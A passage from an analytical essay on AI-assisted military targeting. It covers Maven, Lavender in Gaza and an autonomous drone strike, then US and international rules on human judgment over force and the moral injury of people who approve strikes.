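A more specific warning might be harder to ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 1,000 targets includes five civilian buildings, and that 600 entries rest on old intelligence. If all 600 carry a warning and each takes half an hour to check, the staff need 300 hours. If the war starts the next morning, a commander may well approve them all unchecked. Now suppose that a cross-check with public maps flags four of the five civilian buildings and, by mistake, one in twenty of the other 995 targets. Nine analysts could check those 54 or so flagged targets in about three hours. Each flag would also give them a specific reason to doubt the target, such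 as a school's name on a map.

The cross-check would still miss one building in this example, and staff who relied on it might look less carefully at everything it passed. Its accuracy would also need testing. Air Force Times reports that Maven's overall accuracy in identifying objects is roughly 60 per cent. The new checks may do much better, because finding a school on a public map is easier than recognising a vehicle under a camouflage net, but no error rates for them have been published.

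### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The approvers at Minab may not have known how often their list was wrong, but Israeli officers who worked with a system called Lavender apparently knew its error rate. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, had marked as many as 37,000. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, often only to check that the target was a man.

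The officers said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and then approved its general use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people as militants. A reviewer who checks only whether a voice on a recording is male can't find those errors. The commanders who accepted that error rate made the most important decision about these deaths before the reviewers saw any names.

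The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful. The two sides disagree partly about what to call the software, but also about what the reviewers did, and outsiders have no records that could settle the second question.

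Lavender is the only one of these cases in which the system's users have publicly described their experience. One officer said he had added nothing as a human being except a stamp of approval. Another, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, said that the machine did the job coldly and that this made it easier. He also trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier. These remarks fit the idea of a moral buffer, but they come from a few anonymous men who chose to speak to a critical journalist. They also spoke within months of the events, which is too early to rule out later moral injury.

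### A drone without an operator

On 6 July 2026, a Russian autonomous drone reportedly killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no operator in control. At Minab and in Gaza, a person could still have refused the particular target, but in Zaporizhzhia, if the report is right, the last people who could have prevented the deaths were those who prepared the drone and sent it towards a city. They had no later chance to notice a mistake, and they may not know what the drone hit.

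Of the three cases, this is the closest to the one Sparrow imagined, in which nobody can justly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Yet the people who launched the weapon could foresee that letting it choose its own targets in a city might kill civilians. No testimony from them has come to light, so it's impossible to say whether their lack of control spared them any moral injury.

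### Earlier strikes in Syria, Iraq and Somalia

American forces were using Maven's image recognition in strikes long before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in October 2019 that hit Barakat, a Syrian farm worker. Two friends were driving him home while American special forces raided the Islamic State leader's hideout nearby. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends and tore off Barakat's right arm. The Pentagon rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

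The commander in Barisha was fully in the loop and could have held fire. But no person had noticed the car, so without the software he might have had no decision to make. Adding a machine to the search can make a person responsible for a decision he would otherwise never have faced, and during a raid he may have very little time to find out who is in the vehicle.

Officials rarely confirm civilian harm from strikes that Maven supported. After American strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify the targets. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted to one civilian casualty. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

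Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern, in an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, a date Shabibi takes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi found that harm to civilians in Somalia increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that it had made strikes safer. This counts against the assumption that better recognition must save lives, because one would expect some sign if Maven had sharply reduced civilian deaths.

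But the analysis can't show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised the number of deaths by itself. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven there, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time. Commanders who faced fewer restrictions may have been more willing both to try new software and to put civilians at risk.

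To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare strikes that Maven supported with similar strikes carried out under the same rules without it. They would also need the number of strikes in each group, since total deaths can rise even as deaths per strike fall. The Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes the software supported in Iraq and Syria.

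## What laws and policies require of the human

After strikes like the one at Minab, officials often answer questions about AI by pointing out that a human made the decision. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them, as Oliverio reported. A supervisor can make a real decision only if she has time to examine a target, information beyond the software's output, and authority to refuse. She may also need mental health care, because the work may injure her. Most existing rules cover parts of the first three requirements but not mental health care.

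### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), the think tank where Scharre works, noted that the revision left this phrase unchanged and that American diplomats rely on it at the United Nations.

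The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises this ambiguity. American officials defend the word as flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A person can exercise judgment in this sense without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic as missiles approach has therefore exercised it.

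The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop, though even some officers believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that a person had to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may fairly describe current practice, but the directive doesn't guarantee it.

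The directive requires a review of most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model hasn't selected a target in the directive's sense, because a tank model is too general.

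The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

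For a supervisor, the rules on design and training matter more than the senior review. The screen must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the system's data sources. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and must teach them the system's limits. But the interface requirements concern what the machine is doing, not how good the evidence about the target is, so a screen could meet all of them and still show the lieutenant only one blurred image of a truck.

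The directive's main aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The strike on the drilling rig is hard to classify under this definition because the missile hit the truck the lieutenant had approved, but she never meant to attack well-diggers. The definition more clearly covers cases where a weapon hits something other than its approved target than cases where a supervisor approves the wrong target because she misunderstands the situation.

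### Software that only nominates targets

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a "weapon system". It uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary, which covers one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to function. Maven carries no weapon. A lawyer could argue that it is part of the equipment used in a strike, but a cruise missile can fly to its coordinates without Maven.

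Yet the Department of Defense's list of semi-autonomous weapon functions includes identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected ones. The directive might therefore cover recognition software inside an armed drone but not the same software on a headquarters computer. In Palantir's trial, software sent a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, which makes it even harder to say where the weapon begins.

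Even if the directive covered Maven, the platform would probably count as semi-autonomous and so would not need the senior review. It would still have to meet the rules on realistic testing, understandable screens and training. A realistic test of how often the nominations are wrong would help someone who approves eighty of them a night more than a senior review would.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A wide definition could cover ordinary maps and databases, which commanders would resist. But a definition limited to AI would have missed part of the problem at Minab, where a database from the 1980s mislabeled the school.

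### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had dedicated staff to analyse civilian harm while it developed, tested and fielded weapons. The deadline was 3 September, but in early December it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new version.

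The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that commanders and agency heads "remain accountable" for meeting the memorandum's obligations. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this accountability personal, but in its summary the obligations concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. A commander could meet all of them and still send a lieutenant more targets than she can check. The memorandum also calls for autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command, which protects a commander's authority over the weapon but doesn't by itself give a subordinate the right to question a target.

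Software vendors were another possible source of restraint. Early in 2026, the Pentagon began requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated. If vendors can't set such limits, supervisors depend more on the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

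*Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a report from the Russian news outlet Life.ru, relays details Bloomberg obtained about the unreleased new edition of the joint targeting manual. The manual allows for a future shift from operators who make every decision to AI that initiates action while people watch, citing the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI. A Pentagon official replied that current technology doesn't select and engage targets by itself and that commanders keep full control of each decision.

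Moving from approval to veto would change what happens when a supervisor runs out of time. Suppose software nominates 80 targets, of which one in twenty is wrong, and she has time to examine only 30. If each strike needs her approval and she approves nothing unexamined, the other 50 strikes wait. If the system attacks unless she stops it, those 50 go ahead, and on average 2.5 hit the wrong target. She does the same work in both cases, but in the second she may have to live with deaths she had no chance to prevent.

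The Pentagon is preparing a single headquarters for drone warfare, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but the memo's signatories say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it doesn't. They describe the command's mission as rapid production, adaptation, combat power and "winning the cost exchange" (making the enemy spend more than you do). They also told the planning team to give the services directions by 4 December on career fields for robotics. Those directions could determine a supervisor's duties, training and time in the job.

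### What the Senate proposed

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, so it is easier to change than a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write much of it into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The committee's draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

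The draft is also more specific than the directive about what this involves. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and give them adequate monitoring data
- include ways to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe for manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

After a strike, an inquiry could use the records to establish what the software had shown the lieutenant and when. That might make it harder to blame her for not acting on information she never had, but the records could also show that she had ignored a warning. Either way, she could compare what she remembers with what happened, instead of guessing at her part for years.

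The committee would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not their use to choose nuclear targets. The draft would have the Pentagon "maximize uses" of the technology, so its supervisory rules would apply to a growing number of weapons. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request proposes to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

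None of this is law yet. The House has its own bill, H.R. 8800, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that Congress was still weighing additions to the defence bill on 3 December. It was unclear whether the Senate committee's rules on autonomy would become law.

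### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", by which they mean that a person must have the information, time and authority to make a real decision about force. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them. British policy uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases on its own specifies how much time a supervisor has to decide.

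The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase more content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. **Tracing.** Its actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

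Software that classifies a truck as a launcher while men unload pipe from it fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to a fact that would make any decent commander hold fire. Having the lieutenant press a button doesn't fix this unless she can see the men. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. A general who knew the error rate and accepted responsibility could meet it even if the lieutenant knew nothing. The weapon system might then be under meaningful human control even though the lieutenant had little control herself, and she could still suffer a moral injury.

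In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed firmer limits. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and human supervision that allows timely intervention. Phalanx might comply when firing at missiles on the open sea, but a drone hunting soldiers in a town would not. The proposal covers only weapons that apply force without human intervention, so it again excludes software that only nominates targets.

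The United States has long resisted "meaningful human control" as a legal standard. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials argued that weapons should be judged by whether they carry out their commander's intentions, and that automation can sometimes do this better than manual control. For example, a guided missile that steers away from a school is an improvement on an unguided shell. Russia has argued that each state should choose its own forms of control.

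The American objection is partly right, because manual control is not valuable in itself. But a weapon can do what its user intended when the intention rests on a mistake, as at Minab. Information and time to check prevent such mistakes, and a state could require both without requiring manual control.

### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

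The decision does not require anyone to change how a weapon works or how much time a supervisor gets, but it does give the wording of the rules practical importance. Because the talks proceed by consensus, states that dislike the phrase "meaningful human control" can block it or insist on a looser one. A non-binding text that specified what a person must see before approving an attack might help supervisors more than a vague binding treaty, provided armed forces adopted it in their own orders.

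### Four questions for each rule

The table compares the directive with the Senate committee's draft, the Red Cross position and the two philosophical conditions. The Geneva talks haven't produced a text to include.

| Rule or proposal | Time to decide | Information | Authority to refuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum; operators of supervised autonomous weapons must be able to stop them before unacceptable damage | Good on the system's status and limits, weak on the target | Operators can switch functions off, but have no specific protection if they do | No provision |
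| Senate committee's draft | No reported minimum | Monitoring data, and records of target selection | Operators can intervene or end an attack | No reported provision |
| Red Cross position | Enough for timely intervention | Effects must be predictable | Operators can deactivate the weapon | No provision |
| Tracking and tracing | No minimum | At least one person must understand the system | Implied at most | No provision |

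Most of the entries under authority concern equipment, but a stop button doesn't protect a lieutenant from a commander who punishes her for using it. Military law already obliges soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders. That duty is little help when she isn't sure whether a truck is a launcher, because an order to attack a launcher is legal.

No rule in the table sets a minimum review time, because a fixed minimum would be too long when a missile is incoming and too short when the target is a house full of people. Rules could instead limit how many targets a supervisor reviews in a shift, or forbid attacks on fixed sites until someone has examined a recent image. Either would give the supervisor a definite requirement to cite when a superior told her to hurry.

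### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of autonomy have a strong argument when a person can't act in time, as when a salvo of missiles approaches a ship. The new targeting manual applies this argument to other kinds of combat. Doing so requires evidence that time is also too short in those cases, since there is usually time to check a recent image before striking a building that has stood for ten years.

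If the law required a live human decision for each strike, an enemy could disable a drone force by jamming its radio links. In many cases a person can choose the target before the link fails. This still counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

The most serious argument against keeping people in the decision is that, if a machine made fewer mistakes than people in the same conditions, keeping them involved would lead to more civilian deaths. Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe how fatigue, distress and overload slow drone pilots and cause errors, while AI is immune to such strain. A supervisor who cared most about the well-diggers should prefer the more accurate machine, even if it left her with nothing to do. She would be entitled to ask for test results from conditions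 like hers, and for counts of the targets the machine wrongly spared and wrongly hit.

### The case for keeping people in the decision

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from his own mistake. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

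A supporter of autonomy could use the same story, because Ramos had trained men, air support and several sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. He accepts that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in other uncluttered places, but he objects to letting a machine make the final decision in close combat on the ground.

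Ramos argues that a soldier there has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks software can compare such a scene with learned patterns but can't judge it, and that more data won't solve this. That prediction is risky because recognition software has improved quickly. His point about deception is more durable, because an enemy who learns how the software identifies targets can disguise his fighters as people it wouldn't target. People fall for disguises too, but not all for the same one at once, as a thousand copies of one program might.

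The argument from dignity holds that killing a person is grave enough that another person should consider it first, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. It also holds that having a machine sort people by their heat or outline wrongs even those who may lawfully be killed. Many people share this intuition, but a signature alone doesn't satisfy it, because an officer who spends twenty seconds on a name has hardly considered the person. Anyone who cites dignity as a reason to keep humans in the decision should also want fewer targets per supervisor.

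The two sides come closest on accountability. Zampaglione and Castro cite a line from an old IBM training manual, "a computer can never be held accountable". The Pentagon official NOTUS quotes also places responsibility on people. Ramos could honestly accept responsibility because he had weighed the reports, knew the men who made them and could have told them to wait. The lieutenant might satisfy an inquiry by saying the same after approving eighty nominations, but she would be taking responsibility for a decision that others had largely made.

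Ramos would let AI inform the decision as long as a person makes it. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible even when software only summarised the risks, so his rule may not preserve the sense of responsibility he values. It does preserve the supervisor's chance to refuse, which is worth having however responsible they feel.

### Where moral injury enters the official debate

Moral injury has entered American law through the study of drone crews' mental health that Congress ordered, but debate about autonomy mostly concerns reliability, legality and command. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives the under secretary for personnel only the task of overseeing training. It comes closest to addressing a supervisor's health in its glossary, where the definition of weapon safety rules mentions conditions that can cause "occupational illness".

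Gallego's letter and the Senate draft are also about protecting people. According to DefenseScoop, Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. An American service member's lasting shame after a mistaken strike would ordinarily count as harm, though the article describes the risks as operational.

The strain on drone pilots figures more clearly in arguments for autonomy, because replacing the pilots would remove their suffering along with their fatigue. Zampaglione and Castro report this reasoning but also warn of an accountability gap and a moral buffer. If officials accepted the reasoning without better evidence, they might treat delegation to machines as a mental-health measure, though nobody has shown that it protects the remaining supervisors.

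Other laws and policies understandably don't address the feelings of those who approve strikes. The law of war exists mainly to protect people from attack, and a diplomat who spent the Geneva talks on supervisors' feelings could seem to have the wrong priorities. But some measures would help both groups. If the Senate's repository recorded how many targets a supervisor had reviewed before each failure, and how long she had spent on the wrong one, investigators could see whether overload was causing mistakes. The service could also offer her confidential help after an entry was made, provided it kept that help separate from any inquiry into blame.
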